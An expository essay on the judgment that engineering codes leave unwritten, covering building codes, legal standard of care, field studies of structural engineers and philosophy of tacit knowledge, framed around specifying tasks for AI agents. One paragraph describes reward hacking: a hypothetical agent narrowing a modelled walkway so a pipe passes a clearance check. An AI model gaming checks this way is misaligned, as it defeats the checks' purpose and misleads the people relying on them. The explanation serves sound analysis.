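# What codified rules leave out when specifying engineering tasks for AI agents

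## Engineering codes, professional judgment and AI agents

An engineering code is a written set of technical requirements for a design, including the standards it refers to. Codes set requirements such as the strength of a beam and the width of an exit, and an engineer whose design breaks them will normally not get a building permit. Codes contain only part of what engineers know about making a design work. Engineers learn the rest from teachers, colleagues and their own mistakes. Lawyers and code writers have long had to deal with this gap. It now also concerns anyone who gives an engineering task to an AI agent, which is an AI model that works over many steps with tools such as simulators, design software and file editors.

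Suppose a designer lays out the pipes around a pump in a chemical plant. Every line has the right diameter, no pipe crosses a walkway, and every separation distance is large enough. But one valve needs service every year, and a fitter can't reach it without removing a length of neighboring pipe. The drawing passes every written check, but an experienced piping engineer would still send it back. Schweidtmann and Demeyer (2026) observe in *Engineering process plants as code in the age of agentic AI* that experienced engineers recognize a neat, maintainable layout at a glance, but that it is difficult to write down as a rule what makes a layout so. A company could add a rule about valve clearance that this drawing would fail, but the next clumsy layout would have a different flaw.

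### Codes, standards and specifications

Engineers use the word "code" loosely, for documents with different legal standing. The Congressional Research Service report *Building Codes, Standards, and Regulations* (2025) describes a building code as a set of regulations, written in mandatory and enforceable language, for the design, construction and upkeep of structures. A standard is narrower and contains technical criteria on one topic, such as the composition of a material or the load a structure must carry.

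Most American states and cities base their building codes on a model code, a ready-made text that has no legal force until a government adopts it, with or without changes. The usual one is the International Building Code, which the nonprofit International Code Council publishes and revises every three years. It relies heavily on standards for structural design. An engineer who designs a concrete office block under it takes the wind, snow and earthquake loads from ASCE 7, a standard of the American Society of Civil Engineers, and sizes the concrete members under ACI 318, a standard of the American Concrete Institute. For a steel frame, the material standard is AISC 360. According to an article in STRUCTURE magazine, a jurisdiction that adopts the model code implicitly adopts these standards too. In many other countries, a ministry or agency sets the code directly.

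Volunteers do most of the work of writing building standards. According to *Understanding Building Codes*, a guide from NIST, the US agency that investigates building failures, a standard usually comes from a committee of dozens or even hundreds of experts, balanced among builders, manufacturers, officials and researchers so that no group dominates. Failures or near-failures prompt many of the changes, but new editions appear only every three to six years, so the lessons of a collapse can take years to reach designers.

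An instruction to "design to ACI 318" also leaves open which edition to use. The 2021 International Building Code refers to the 2019 edition, as S.K. Ghosh Associates' *Major Reference Standard Updates for the 2021 IBC* shows, while the American Concrete Institute's *318 Building Code Portal* now offers the 2025 edition. A city that still uses the 2021 model code holds its designers to the 2019 text unless it has amended the reference. But the article in STRUCTURE magazine warns that professional duty can require designers to follow a stricter newer rule before any authority has adopted it, if most engineers in the area know of the rule and agree that designers should follow it.

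A project specification applies to one job. It forms part of the contract and tells the contractor which materials, workmanship and tests the job needs. In the introduction to its *Building Code Requirements for Structural Concrete (ACI 318-19)* (2019), the American Concrete Institute advises against a general clause telling the contractor to comply with the code, because the contractor can rarely take responsibility for requirements that depend on detailed knowledge of the design. The designer should instead work out what the code requires for the job and put that in the contract. Giving an AI agent a code and a one-line brief is roughly what the institute advises against.

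A prescriptive requirement fixes the method or dimension, such as the maximum distance between studs on the first floor of a two-story house. A performance-based requirement fixes the result, such as the maximum compressive stress in the lumber, and lets the designer choose how to achieve it. Most building codes rely on prescriptive requirements, according to the Congressional Research Service. But a building official may approve a material or method that the International Building Code does not cover if it meets the intent of the provisions, according to the International Code Council's *Effective Use of the International Building Code*. The council's *2018 ICCPC Users Guide*, written for its performance-based code, acknowledges that prescriptive codes require an alternative to be equivalent but don't describe how to demonstrate it.

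Australia, New Zealand and Spain have moved further toward performance-based codes. Meacham Associates' *PBC Concepts and Trends* (2021) describes the layers that such codes tend to share: a broad goal, functional requirements, measurable requirements, methods of verification and examples of acceptable solutions. These layers put more of the purpose into the text, which should help any reader who lacks a practitioner's background. Somebody still has to notice that a house will carry an unusual load when applying the stud rule, or choose the load and the method of analysis when applying the stress limit.

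### Minimum requirements and the person who applies them

ACI 318 is unusually explicit about its limits. Its introduction says that a building code sets only the minimum requirements necessary for public health and safety. An owner or engineer may set stricter requirements, but no one may go below the minimum. The code covers the usual types of buildings and does not specifically address design questions raised by structures such as silos, chimneys and blast-resistant structures.

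Part of the reason is that the code is written as a legal text. According to the preface, the code cannot include background or suggestions for carrying out the intent of a provision, because the committee writes it so that a government can adopt it without changing a word. The American Concrete Institute puts that material in a commentary, which is printed in a column beside the code but is not part of it. This arrangement suits a legislature, but it means that a file containing only the mandatory provisions lacks much of the reasoning behind them.

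Section 1.3.2 of the code is a single sentence stating that the code does not address all design considerations. The commentary beside it adds that the "minimum requirements in this Code do not replace sound professional judgment" or the professional's knowledge of the particular project, its site and its unusual circumstances. The institute's companion code for factory-made and site-cast components, *Structural Precast Concrete* (2025), repeats the passage and marks it as identical to ACI 318, which indicates that the 2025 edition of the main code kept it.

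Such sentences may partly reflect fear of lawsuits, since the same volume disclaims liability at length. The disclaimer also describes the reader the committee had in mind as someone who is competent to evaluate the document's significance and limitations and who will accept responsibility for applying it. An AI system might come to meet the first condition, but whether it could meet the second depends on law and on who can answer for a mistake.

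American law ties that responsibility to a license. States license engineers based on education, supervised experience and examinations, and ACI 318 assigns its decisions to a "licensed design professional". On a building project, the engineer in charge of the structural design is the engineer of record. *Structural Plan Review Philosophy*, an article by the WABO-SEAW Liaison Committee of building officials and structural engineers in Washington State, notes that this engineer is ultimately liable for the design.

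The committee used a real case to consider when a government reviewer should defer to engineering judgment, meaning an engineer's decision about assumptions, methods or results that no written rule or calculation settles. An engineer had used a simplified analysis to design a squat concrete structure with walls around nearly the whole perimeter. The reviewer asked whether the design allowed for accidental eccentricity. This is an assumed offset of the building's mass that makes it twist in an earthquake, and ASCE 7 has rules on it.

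The committee printed three possible replies. In the first, the engineer points to the low stresses in the walls and to a similar building on which a full analysis had changed nothing. In the second, the engineer does a short calculation. Five percent of a 76.7-foot dimension, times a sideways force of 238.3 kips (a kip is 1,000 pounds of force), gives a twisting moment of about 914 foot-kips. That adds roughly 5.9 percent to the shear in walls loaded to about a quarter of their capacity. In the third, the engineer says that, in 30 years of experience, such structures need no further analysis. The committee would accept the first two replies and rejects the third. On this view, judgment is a decision the engineer can support with reasons that another engineer can examine, and long experience alone is not such a reason.

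### The standard of care

When a design goes wrong and the client sues, the court judges the engineer against the standard of care, which is the skill and judgment that members of the profession ordinarily use in similar circumstances. This is different from a published standard such as ASCE 7. The model jury instruction in New Jersey Courts' *Professional Liability of an Architect/Engineer* (1995) refers to an architect's knowledge, skill, judgment and taste, and a footnote deletes "taste" for engineers. Jurors usually cannot work out ordinary practice for themselves, so courts learn much of what the law requires of an engineer from other engineers who testify as expert witnesses.

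The professional standard of care does not require perfection. A Minnesota city sued its architects after water seeped into the basement of a new city hall addition, arguing that any design carries an implied warranty of fitness. In *City of Mounds View v. Walijarvi*, Justice Todd (1978) rejected that argument. He reasoned that designers must allow for factors that nobody can measure precisely, and that even the best engineers can misjudge them. He would have accepted strict liability if structural design were little more than the mechanical application of fixed physical principles. The city could still argue that the architects had been negligent.

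Complying with a building code does not settle whether a designer was negligent. In *Collingwood v. General Electric Real Estate Equities, Inc.*, Judge Greene wrote separately to reject any holding that compliance with North Carolina's building code absolutely protects a designer from liability. He cited the general rule that a person who obeys a regulation can still be negligent if a reasonable person would have taken further precautions. ConstructionRisk's *Violation of New York City Ordinance Does Not Constitute Negligence Per Se* (2011) gives the example of a code that fixes the spacing of balcony rails at six inches. An architect who follows it may well have been careful enough, but a court would look at the facts, including whether the balcony is in a busy place.

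In an opinion piece for ENR, a construction trade magazine, the structural engineer Jon Schmidt complains that codes have grown so long and detailed that they now try to legislate design outcomes, leaving little room for judgment. He argues that courts look to what competent engineers ordinarily do, which codes purport to spell out, so an engineer who departs from the letter of a code takes on more legal risk. He would make only objectives and basic principles binding and move the detailed methods into a commentary. His complaint is compatible with the court rulings. A breach of a written rule is easy to show, but showing a lapse of judgment takes an expert witness, so engineers will naturally guard more against breaches. Breaches are also easier to show than lapses of judgment when a computer program does the checking.

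### What an AI agent has to work from

An agent could design the pump piping described at the start of this section. It might read a description of the process, run a simulator to find the flow rates, call a routing program and write the drawing files. Its task specification is everything it receives that defines what counts as doing the task. Here that could be a brief for the pump, the applicable codes, drawings of an earlier plant and a list of acceptance criteria. Some of the criteria can become rule checks, which are programs that each test whether a design satisfies one written rule. A check might compare the coordinates of every pipe with the space reserved for a walkway. If it finds a pipe crossing that space, the agent reroutes the pipe and the check runs again.

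Developers can also use scores of this kind to train a model, as a reward that the training process pushes the model to increase. A developer could, for instance, award one point for each check that a finished layout passes. The points would be a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developer wants, which is a plant that people can run and maintain safely. Reward hacking means raising the measured score in a way that defeats its purpose. For example, an agent could gain a point by narrowing the walkway in the computer model until the pipe no longer crossed it, but an operator would still walk into the pipe. The layout with the blocked valve would earn full marks even without reward hacking, because nobody had written a check for access to valves.

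Agents already do part of this work. In October 2026 Schweidtmann and Demeyer described AI systems that turn written process descriptions into plant flowsheets and simulations about as well as expert engineers. They also described agents that coordinate several engineering subtasks and tools that answer plain-language questions about piping diagrams. They say Demeyer's early industrial pilots on individual projects point to substantially faster design iterations, but they give no figures, and Demeyer founded a company that sells such software. They add that demonstrating a workflow is still far from producing a design ready for construction. Their evidence covers only process plants, and tests of agents on other engineering tasks have had more varied results.

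They recommend that agents propose changes, conventional software do the calculations and checks, and engineers review and authorize every change before its release. They also acknowledge that agents can propose designs faster than anyone can check them. A small number of experienced people would therefore have to catch whatever the specification and the checks miss. In the case of the blocked valve, the slowest and most expensive reviewer would have to catch the problem in the last step.

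How much codified rules leave out is partly an empirical matter. Researchers who watched engineers use codes found them doing a good deal that no provision mentions. Some of this is convention that could easily be written down, but some may be impossible to codify. An agent whose model was trained on textbooks, commentaries and old project files may already have absorbed norms that its task specification omits. Written rules also exist partly because experienced engineers have sometimes judged wrongly. The question is which parts of competent practice an agent would lack if it had only the written rules, and what their absence means for the design, the agent's training and the people who must approve its work.

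## How engineers use codes at work

Most of the evidence on how engineers use codes day to day comes from ethnography, in which a researcher spends weeks or months among a group of people, watching what they do and asking them about it. The ethnographers discussed here studied structural engineers, who make sure that buildings can carry their loads. In one office, where a researcher looked specifically at codes, engineers generally followed them to the letter, but sometimes they had to decide whether a provision fit the job.

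### Judgment before and after the calculation

Gainsburg (2007), in *The Mathematical Disposition of Structural Engineers*, observed and interviewed engineers in two firms to study the role of mathematics in their work. Three of the tasks she observed concerned buildings that did not exist yet. The fourth concerned an existing building, but the engineers had little information about it besides 50-year-old drawings. The engineers could not measure the structures whose behavior they had to predict, so they had to start by making assumptions.

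For the engineers, the hard part was choosing and defending assumptions that simplified the structure and its surroundings. In a school mathematics problem, the teacher supplies the assumptions. Once the engineers had settled on theirs, they could usually show that the design was strong enough with little more than a codebook calculation or a program's "solve" command. They called the skill behind these choices engineering judgment. They found it hard to describe, although they all seemed to recognize it when they saw it.

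Engineers also used judgment when a calculation gave an unfavorable result. Suppose a beam is too weak according to the calculation. The engineer can choose a bigger beam, which adds weight and cost, or change the model, for instance by including some stiffness at the beam's ends that the first version ignored. The new model may be more accurate, or it may hide a real weakness, and the engineer has to decide which is more likely.

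The engineers also compared calculated results with other evidence, including what a contractor could build for the money, and sometimes rejected designs that the mathematics had "proved" sound. One engineer said he could analyze his current projects entirely with approximate methods, but no building department or outside reviewer would accept the result. He therefore worked out the answer first, then set up the computer model to produce it. An expert who knows how a frame behaves may catch modeling errors this way, but an engineer with a mistaken hunch could use the same procedure to hide the evidence against it.

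The calculations that engineers hand over at the end of a job usually leave out this back-and-forth. Engineers write a clean mathematical justification afterward, because a faithful account of the process would only confuse the people checking it. Old project files therefore record less of the engineers' judgment than they appear to, which limits what an AI agent could learn from them.

In *Developing Skeptical Reverence for Mathematics*, Gainsburg (2012) used "skeptical reverence" to describe the engineers' attitude to mathematics. They could not imagine working without it, but they did not treat its results as the final authority. They mostly used mathematics that schools teach by ninth grade, and they used it with great fluency. An engineer with too much reverence might trust a wrong computer model, and one with too much skepticism might ignore a valid warning from a calculation. She argues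 that either extreme creates safety and economic risks.

For the later paper, she interviewed ten civil engineering students and two recent graduates to find out how this attitude develops. Students who had never worked in engineering were more likely to believe that class exercises matched the problems they would face at work. They often checked whether an answer was realistic by comparing it with worked examples from class. Only two students, both with work experience, noticed that instructors sometimes make a problem less realistic to teach a technique. Twelve people from one university are too few to show how judgment develops, but a longer comparison of school and work in Oregon found a similar difference.

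### Prescriptive and evaluative use

For the Oregon study, *Design Codes in Structural Engineering Practice and Education* (Barner and Brown, 2020), a researcher spent three months as a part-time intern at a private architecture and engineering firm. He did about 16 hours a week of ordinary junior work, assisted on 18 projects, and spent the rest of each week observing and interviewing. He observed 20 structural engineers in depth, from new hires to a veteran of 46 years, and 12 of them held professional licenses. He also spent six months in four undergraduate courses, where he attended the lectures, did the homework and took the exams.

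In what Barner and Brown call prescriptive use, an engineer applies part of a code with little or no interpretation of the ideas behind it. In evaluative use, the engineer relies on judgment, skepticism about the provision, or knowledge of the fundamentals to decide how, or whether, to apply it. Engineers at the firm generally used codes prescriptively, to look up loads and to check that each part of a structure stayed within its limits. Evaluative use came up occasionally, but the researchers did not count the cases, so it is unclear how much of an engineer's work depends on it.

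The students practiced only prescriptive use, although their instructors explained some of the assumptions behind the rules. In the course on reinforced concrete, for example, the instructor pointed out that ACI 318 lets engineers count on only 75 percent of a beam's calculated shear strength, because shear failure is hard to predict. The American highway bridge code uses 90 percent because, he said, it has a better model of shear. He showed the class a simple, conservative formula for the concrete's contribution to shear strength, and a set of more detailed formulas for engineers who need to find extra capacity. But no homework or exam problem gave the students a reason to use the detailed formulas.

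The steel design instructor worried that students who heard about too many assumptions would not know which ones mattered. Her homework specified when to calculate a certain factor and when to use the cautious default, without giving a reason for either. One instructor admitted that they teach codes as "cookbooks". A department head at the firm remembered leaving school believing the code was "gospel" and quickly losing that belief.

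### A beam with a rafter every 24 inches

One of the evaluative cases came from the researcher's own work as an intern, when he had to design a hip beam for a canopy. A hip beam is the sloping timber beam along the line where two faces of a roof meet. When the beam bends under load, its top edge is in compression. If the beam is slender, that edge can bow sideways and the whole beam can twist, which engineers call lateral torsional buckling.

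The American timber standard, the *National Design Specification*, deals with this through a stability factor of at most 1.0. The engineer multiplies the timber's bending strength by this factor. With a factor of 0.8, for example, the engineer can count on only 80 percent of that strength and may need a deeper beam. The standard allows a factor of 1.0 if supports at the ends keep the beam from rotating and the compression edge is supported "throughout its length" to keep it from moving sideways. Otherwise the engineer calculates the factor from the beam's dimensions and material.

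On the canopy, rafters met the hip beam every 24 inches and held its edge in place only at those points. Read literally, "throughout its length" might require continuous support, such as a deck fixed along the whole edge. Given the requirement's purpose, separate supports might also be acceptable if they were close enough together to stop the beam from buckling between them. The standard did not specify whether 24 inches was close enough, and the researcher could not tell, despite having two degrees in civil engineering with an emphasis on structures. He could assume a factor of 1.0 and risk an unsafe beam, or spend more time calculating a lower factor.

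He asked a senior engineer, who said the rafters gave more than enough support. In a later interview, the engineer explained that his confidence came from a graduate course. The class had visited a laboratory where a slender steel beam was carrying several thousand pounds. When it began to buckle sideways, the instructor had someone push on it with a yardstick, and the buckling stopped. This taught the engineer how little force it takes to keep a beam straight. The researcher replied that he'd had no idea how small that force was.

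The yardstick is good evidence that a weak brace can be enough, but poorer evidence of how far apart braces can be, which was also in doubt with the rafters. The engineer presumably drew on other experience to judge the spacing. Barner and Brown report no calculation to confirm this judgment, although the standard's method for finding the stability factor could have been used to check it. In this case the written rules did offer a safe way forward, and experience mainly saved time and material. An AI agent that can run the longer calculation in seconds might lose little by doing so, provided it noticed that "throughout" was open to interpretation.

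### Decisions to exceed the code or go outside it

In other cases, engineers at the firm thought the code demanded too little. ASCE 7, the standard for loads, sorts buildings into risk categories, and a building in a higher category must withstand larger forces. One project involved uncertain conditions around the foundation of a nearby structure. An engineer remarked to the department head, who had to put a professional seal on the design, that the building was only in category II. The head answered that a building might belong in a higher category even if ASCE 7 permitted the lower one.

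The department head later gave the example of a chemical plant. The commentary to the 2010 edition of ASCE 7 allowed some buildings that contain toxic or explosive substances to stay in category II if a spill would not affect the neighbors. The head imagined such a plant collapsing in an earthquake, killing workers and polluting the site, and its engineers explaining that they had designed it to code. The head was guessing about where the provision came from and expected most local authorities to reject it. Barner and Brown do not report whether the firm moved its own project to a higher category.

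The engineers did not always act on their doubts. One team was designing bollards to stop a truck from ramming an airport building. The client had asked for a K4 crash rating, as defined in a federal guide to site security. Some of the engineers suggested a higher rating or an extra safety factor, since nobody could predict the weight, speed and angle of the truck, or whether it would carry explosives. The team kept the K4 rating because the client wanted it and they were already struggling to pass the forces of a K4 impact into the existing structure. An engineer who followed the client's requirement without question would have chosen the same rating.

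One engineer from those discussions also said that in early designs for offices or a mezzanine, the firm often raises the weights it designs for by 25 percent. ASCE 7 requires a typical office floor to carry at least 50 pounds per square foot of people, furniture and other movable loads, so applying the increase to that figure would give 62.5. The engineer explained that plans change and nobody wants to go back and redesign things. A margin above the code minimum may therefore reflect a wish to avoid rework as much as a judgment about safety.

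Sometimes the code did not cover the situation. *Conceptual Representations in the Workplace and Classroom Settings* (Barner, Brown and Gestson, 2019) describes two engineers designing a roof next to a taller building. Wind can blow snow off a high roof and pile it on a lower one, and ASCE 7 has a method for calculating the weight of such a drift. But the taller building had a parapet, a low wall along the edge of its roof, and the method did not cover snow blown over a parapet onto a lower roof.

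They took the problem to a senior engineer, who later told the researcher that the two were stuck on how the equation worked when they should have asked how the principle behind it applied. If the lower roof is six stories down, any wind strong enough to lift the snow over the edge will carry it away from the building, so the senior engineer would ignore the drift. At one story down, the engineer would include it. Three stories fell into a "gray zone" that called for either a cautious design or a good justification. A company could write the two easy answers into a rule, but it would still have to choose a cutoff between them, and the senior engineer had none to offer.

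Even an exact number in a code may have a weaker basis than it appears to. One engineer had heard at a conference that the height limit in ASCE 7 for certain buildings with concrete shear walls, which resist sideways forces, had nothing to do with earthquakes. The researcher confirmed that the 160-foot limit goes back to city planning. Los Angeles had restricted buildings to 13 stories since about the early 1900s, and California's structural engineers later carried the limit into their seismic recommendations. The engineer was right about the zoning but misremembered the height and dated the zoning to the 1950s. The conference speaker advised engineers to challenge the code. That is reasonable up to a point, but an engineer who wanted to exceed the limit would still need an analysis, because its history does not make a taller building safe.

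### Rules of thumb

Engineers also rely on numbers that appear in no code. In *Structural Engineering Heuristics in an Engineering Workplace and Academic Environments*, Barner, Brown and Linton (2020) used the same internship to study heuristics, quick and often approximate ways of solving a problem. They call a heuristic practice-based if a firm or an engineer developed it through experience with similar projects, and profession-based if it rests on the fundamentals of the field. Profession-based heuristics are more likely to work elsewhere.

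In his first week, the researcher needed to know the weight of an existing roof. An engineer told him to assume 15 pounds per square foot and called the figure one of the firm's "lineages of ideas". The following week he used it again for another roof. The same engineer accepted the number but wanted him to understand it, and went through the parts with him:

| Part of the roof | Pounds per square foot |
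|---|---|
| Composition roofing | 2.2 |
| Wood sheathing | 2.0 |
| Asphalt shingles | 2.5 |
| Insulation | 0.1 |
| Gypsum ceiling | 2.8 |
| Total of listed parts | 9.6 |
| Framing, pipes and equipment | about 5 |

The weights came from a sheet photocopied from a joist manufacturer's manual about 20 years earlier. The figure of 15 pounds would fit in one line of an agent's brief, but an agent with only that line might also use it for a roof with heavy clay tiles, where it would be too low. The list of parts lets the user see when the figure no longer applies.

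The firm had already lost track of the reason for another of its numbers. Its standard drawing for certain roof trusses allowed a 500-pound load, such as new air-conditioning equipment, within 6 inches of a joint and required extra steel for a load farther away. On one project, the joist manufacturer set the limit at 3 inches, so the researcher asked where the 6 inches had come from. A senior engineer did not know but thought it was probably from another manufacturer. The engineers changed the drawing to 3 inches, and the senior one joked that it would be 2 inches someday. The firm had written down the rule without the reason, so nobody could say whether the old limit had been wrong.

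Engineers learn many of the profession-based heuristics from textbooks and courses. One is the portal method, for a building frame under a sideways load. Such a frame usually has more unknown forces than the equations of equilibrium can determine. The engineer sketches how the frame will bend, finds the points where the curve reverses and treats each as a hinge. A hinge carries no bending, so each one supplies an extra equation, and the engineer can then estimate the forces by hand. Engineers can use the result to size a frame early in design or to check software output.

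Other heuristics of this type concern proportion. In the concrete course, students compared several beams and found that bending strength depended most on the depth of the beam and the amount and strength of its steel, and least on the width of the beam and the strength of the concrete. An engineer at the firm said it was more useful in meetings to know whether an architect's change would alter a load by 5 percent or 200 percent than to remember a particular beam size. The textbooks in a model's training data probably describe the portal method many times, but the data is unlikely to include one firm's figure for the weight of a roof.

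### Categories of engineering knowledge

Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer and historian, sorted engineering knowledge into six categories in *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990). Diane Bailey and Julie Gainsburg later applied his scheme to three fairly small structural engineering firms in the San Francisco Bay Area. One specialized in earthquake upgrades, another in tilt-up construction and the third in multistory steel buildings. *What Structural Engineers Know* (Schmidt, 2008) reports that Bailey and Gainsburg renamed two of Vincenti's categories and added four.

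| Category | What it covers | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental design concepts | How a device works and the form it normally takes | Vincenti |
| Structural systems criteria | Specific numerical targets that engineers derive from general goals | Vincenti's "criteria and specifications", renamed |
| Theoretical tools | Formulas and methods of calculation | Vincenti |
| Quantitative data | Properties of materials, tolerances, safety factors | Vincenti |
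| Rules of thumb and estimates | Knowledge that engineers gain mostly on the job and often hold unconsciously | Vincenti's "practical considerations", renamed |
| Design instrumentalities | Procedures, ways of thinking and skills of judgment | Vincenti |
| Appropriate structural elements | Choosing components that satisfy the constraints | Added |
| Construction feasibility and ease | Finding solutions that contractors can build economically | Added |
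| Organization of work | Managing a project and the order and timing of its tasks | Added |
| Engineering politics | Dealing with clients, architects and contractors, and understanding their jobs | Added |

Codes mainly supply criteria and data, along with many formulas, but contain much less about Vincenti's other categories of engineering knowledge. Stacey, Eckert and colleagues (2025) note in *Methods as a form of engineering knowledge* that one of these categories, practical considerations, includes how people will use and maintain a product. A designer who puts a valve where no fitter can reach it lacks this knowledge.

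Schmidt thinks the four additions fit into Vincenti's original scheme. Ease of construction, for example, is a practical consideration. He may be right, but the longer list helps someone writing a task for an outsider, who probably doesn't know what a local contractor can build cheaply.

Bailey and Gainsburg also recorded where the engineers' knowledge came from. More than 70 percent of what they observed came from practice, and the rest was knowledge the profession had already established. IESE Business School's *Practice trumps theory for engineers* (2010), a summary of a later paper from this research, reports that knowledge from practice predominated at the start and end of a project, and that engineers drew most on textbooks and manuals in the middle. Codes therefore seem to help least when engineers choose a concept and when they deal with problems during construction.

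The 70 percent figure does not measure importance, since one load from a standard can determine the size of every beam in a building. Knowledge from practice can also be easy to write down, as the firm in Oregon could have done with its roof weight. Bailey and Gainsburg described established knowledge as a requirement for entering the workplace and a foundation for what engineers learn there.

Stacey and colleagues identify another gap in Vincenti's scheme, which he based on aircraft design before computer tools were widespread. They argue that it has no proper place for methods, meaning explicit, teachable procedures. In failure modes and effects analysis, for example, a team lists the ways a product could fail and rates how likely and how serious each one is. A company can record much of its know-how in such methods, but the results still depend on the skill of the people using them. Stacey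 and colleagues also cite a report from Danish engineering companies that only experienced managers seemed to dare to use the flexibility in their methods.

### Whether the judgments were right

These field studies are much better evidence that engineers use judgment than that their judgment is good, because none of the researchers tested whether the engineers had judged correctly. Nobody measured the snow on the lower roof, and a truck may never hit the bollards. Engineers rarely find out either, since a building that stands for decades may have been designed well, overdesigned, or never exposed to a load that would test it.

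Much of the evidence also consists of engineers explaining their own skill. In Oregon, they often did so in interviews some time after the decision, when they had good reason to make it sound carefully considered. Gainsburg found that engineers tidy up their calculations afterward, which suggests that they may tidy up their recollections too.

The samples are also small. The studies cover at most six firms, two in Gainsburg's study, three in the Bay Area and one in Oregon, and all of them practiced structural engineering. Barner and Brown chose their firm partly because it was willing to take part. They aimed to describe it in depth and don't claim that other firms work the same way. Barner and colleagues acknowledge that starting in the workplace and finishing in the classroom may have biased what the researcher noticed. But because he had to do the work himself, he ran into gaps in the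 rules that an observer might have missed. Other firms probably need to interpret their codes too, though how often engineers do so may well differ in a field such as chemical or electrical engineering.

Commercial pressure makes good judgment even harder to recognize from outside. Gainsburg restricts the term "judgment" to decisions that draw on knowledge of physical behavior and excludes economic and political considerations, but in practice these can be hard to separate. *Engineering Judgment and the Design That Got Away* (2004) describes house construction in Florida, where contractors pressed engineers to keep costs down and designs inadequate for high winds spread despite analysis that contradicted them. The engineers of the airport bollards also weighed a technical doubt against what their client wanted. They may have been right to keep the lower rating, but a researcher watching them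 work could not have known whether they were.

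## Why part of engineering practice stays unwritten

The engineers Gainsburg observed found their own judgment hard to describe. This may be because nobody had ever asked them to write it down, or because some of it can't be written down, in which case longer codes would not supply it. Michael Polanyi, Gilbert Ryle and Ludwig Wittgenstein each gave an argument relevant to the second possibility, though people often cite these arguments as proving more than they do.

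### Polanyi on skills and teaching

Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, observes that people ride bicycles without knowing how they keep their balance, and sometimes with wrong ideas about it. A cyclist must in some sense know which movements to make, since she makes them, but she can't say what they are. This is tacit knowledge, which people use in practice but have not put into words, or cannot fully put into words.

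Polanyi argues that people rely on many details while attending to something else. Someone who recognizes a friend attends to the whole face and relies on its features without examining them. People can usually report what they attend to, but often not what they rely on. If they switch their attention to the details, they perform worse, as when a batsman looks at his bat and misses the ball. So people using a skill know more than they can tell. Polanyi supports this with experiments in which psychologists showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects learned when to expect a shock, but when asked which syllables had warned them, they named the wrong ones.

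Polanyi admits that outsiders can sometimes describe what the skilled person can't. Motion studies identify some of the movements that make up a skill, though he thinks they are always incomplete. Elsewhere he gave a formula for riding a bicycle. A rider who tips by an angle α should steer into a curve on that side, with a radius r proportional to v²/α, where v is the speed. The sociologist Harry Collins, quoted in Thornton's *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* (2013), remarks that no human could ride by working this out, but a robot with faster reactions might. Collins concludes that this part of cycling is "not quite so tacit after all". Thornton objects that programming a robot doesn't change what the cyclist knows. He is right about the cyclist, but someone writing instructions for a machine cares more about whether anybody can describe the task, and others may be able to when the expert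 can't.

Polanyi's argument about teaching is harder to rebut. He argues that an instructor's words work only if the pupil makes an intelligent effort to carry them out. Definitions of things in the world ultimately depend on pointing at examples, and the pupil has to discover what the examples have in common, which the teacher was unable to say. Medical students can read the symptoms of a disease in a textbook, but they have to learn at the bedside how to apply what they read. A trainee inspector who has memorized the definition of an unacceptable crack is in much the same position until someone shows her a few. Written instructions therefore always depend on something the reader contributes, but the argument doesn't show how much, or how far better instructions could reduce it.

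### Ryle's regress

Ryle was attacking the idea that an action is intelligent only because the person first thinks of a rule or fact about how to do it. Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, argues that this idea leads to an infinite regress:

1. Suppose that doing anything intelligently requires first considering a rule for doing it.
2. Considering a rule is itself something people can do well or badly. They may, for instance, pick a rule that doesn't suit the situation.
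3. To do that well, a person would first have to consider another rule, about how to choose and use rules.
4. Using that rule well would require yet another, and so on forever, so nobody could ever start.
5. But people do act intelligently, so they can't always need to consider a rule first.

Gilbert Ryle imagines a clever chess player who teaches a stupid opponent every rule and maxim he can. The opponent learns them all by heart and still plays badly, because he may not think of the right maxim when he needs it or may not see how to apply it. Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, makes the same point about an instruction manual, which is useless to someone who doesn't know what a screwdriver is or how to use one. A second manual could explain screwdrivers, but the reader would have to know how to use that manual too.

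The regress proves that some step in applying a rule must happen without a further rule to guide it. The step varies from case to case, and so does whether it is difficult. The argument does not identify anything that nobody could write down. Ryle says it is always possible in principle, if not in practice, to state why a skilled person tends to succeed. He also says that experts can only show what they know, not tell it. The two remarks are compatible if stating the reasons for a success does not pass on the ability to repeat it.

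Even veteran engineers look up the design load for an office floor, so Ryle's view that rules help only the half-trained describes engineering codes poorly, though it may be true of chess maxims. *What Makes Engineering, Engineering?* (2012), a structural engineering conference paper, is closer to practice. It describes engineering as skill and judgment that people acquire only through experience, and objects that attempts to define the profession often focus on its facts instead.

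Machines can apply rules in spite of the regress, because a computer's circuits carry out an instruction without consulting another one. The design educator Robert Mann, quoted in Invention & Technology's *How Engineers Lose Touch*, argues that designers never know the sequence of steps at the beginning, and that if they did, a computer could do the whole job. His argument fits a program that only runs steps a programmer has laid out. An AI agent chooses many of its steps as it goes, so not knowing the sequence in advance is no longer a barrier in itself.

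### Wittgenstein on going on in the same way

Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) raises a difficulty about what a rule requires. A teacher trains a pupil to write series of numbers, then tells him to keep adding 2. The pupil does this correctly up to 1,000, then writes 1,004, 1,008 and 1,012. When the teacher protests, the pupil answers that he thought this was what he was supposed to do. Everything he wrote up to 1,000 fits both "add 2" and "add 2 up to 1,000 and 4 after that".

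The teacher could explain what "add 2" means, but the pupil could also misunderstand the words and examples in the explanation. If understanding a rule always meant interpreting it, each interpretation would need another, and no rule would ever settle a case. Wittgenstein still holds that the pupil has made a mistake. He concludes that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation, and that people show this grasp in what they go on to do within a shared practice. Philosophers still disagree about what makes 1,004 wrong.

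In the same way, a code provision and its worked examples do not by themselves determine how to treat a new kind of structure. Trained readers usually agree anyway, just as people agree about adding 2. Whether an AI model would apply the provision as an engineer would should be tested rather than settled by argument. Wittgenstein's argument applies equally to arithmetic, where it causes no trouble in practice, so it can't explain why an engineering code leaves more room for doubt than a multiplication table.

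### Collins and the laser builders

Polanyi's examples mix several kinds of knowledge, which Collins separates in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010). Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if someone made the effort. Somatic tacit knowledge is what the body can do but people can't describe, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society or group, and newcomers have to learn it by taking part. Riding through traffic, for example, takes a sense of what other road users will expect and tolerate, which differs from city to city. Collins calls the relational kind weak, the somatic kind medium and the collective kind strong, according to how hard each is to put into words.

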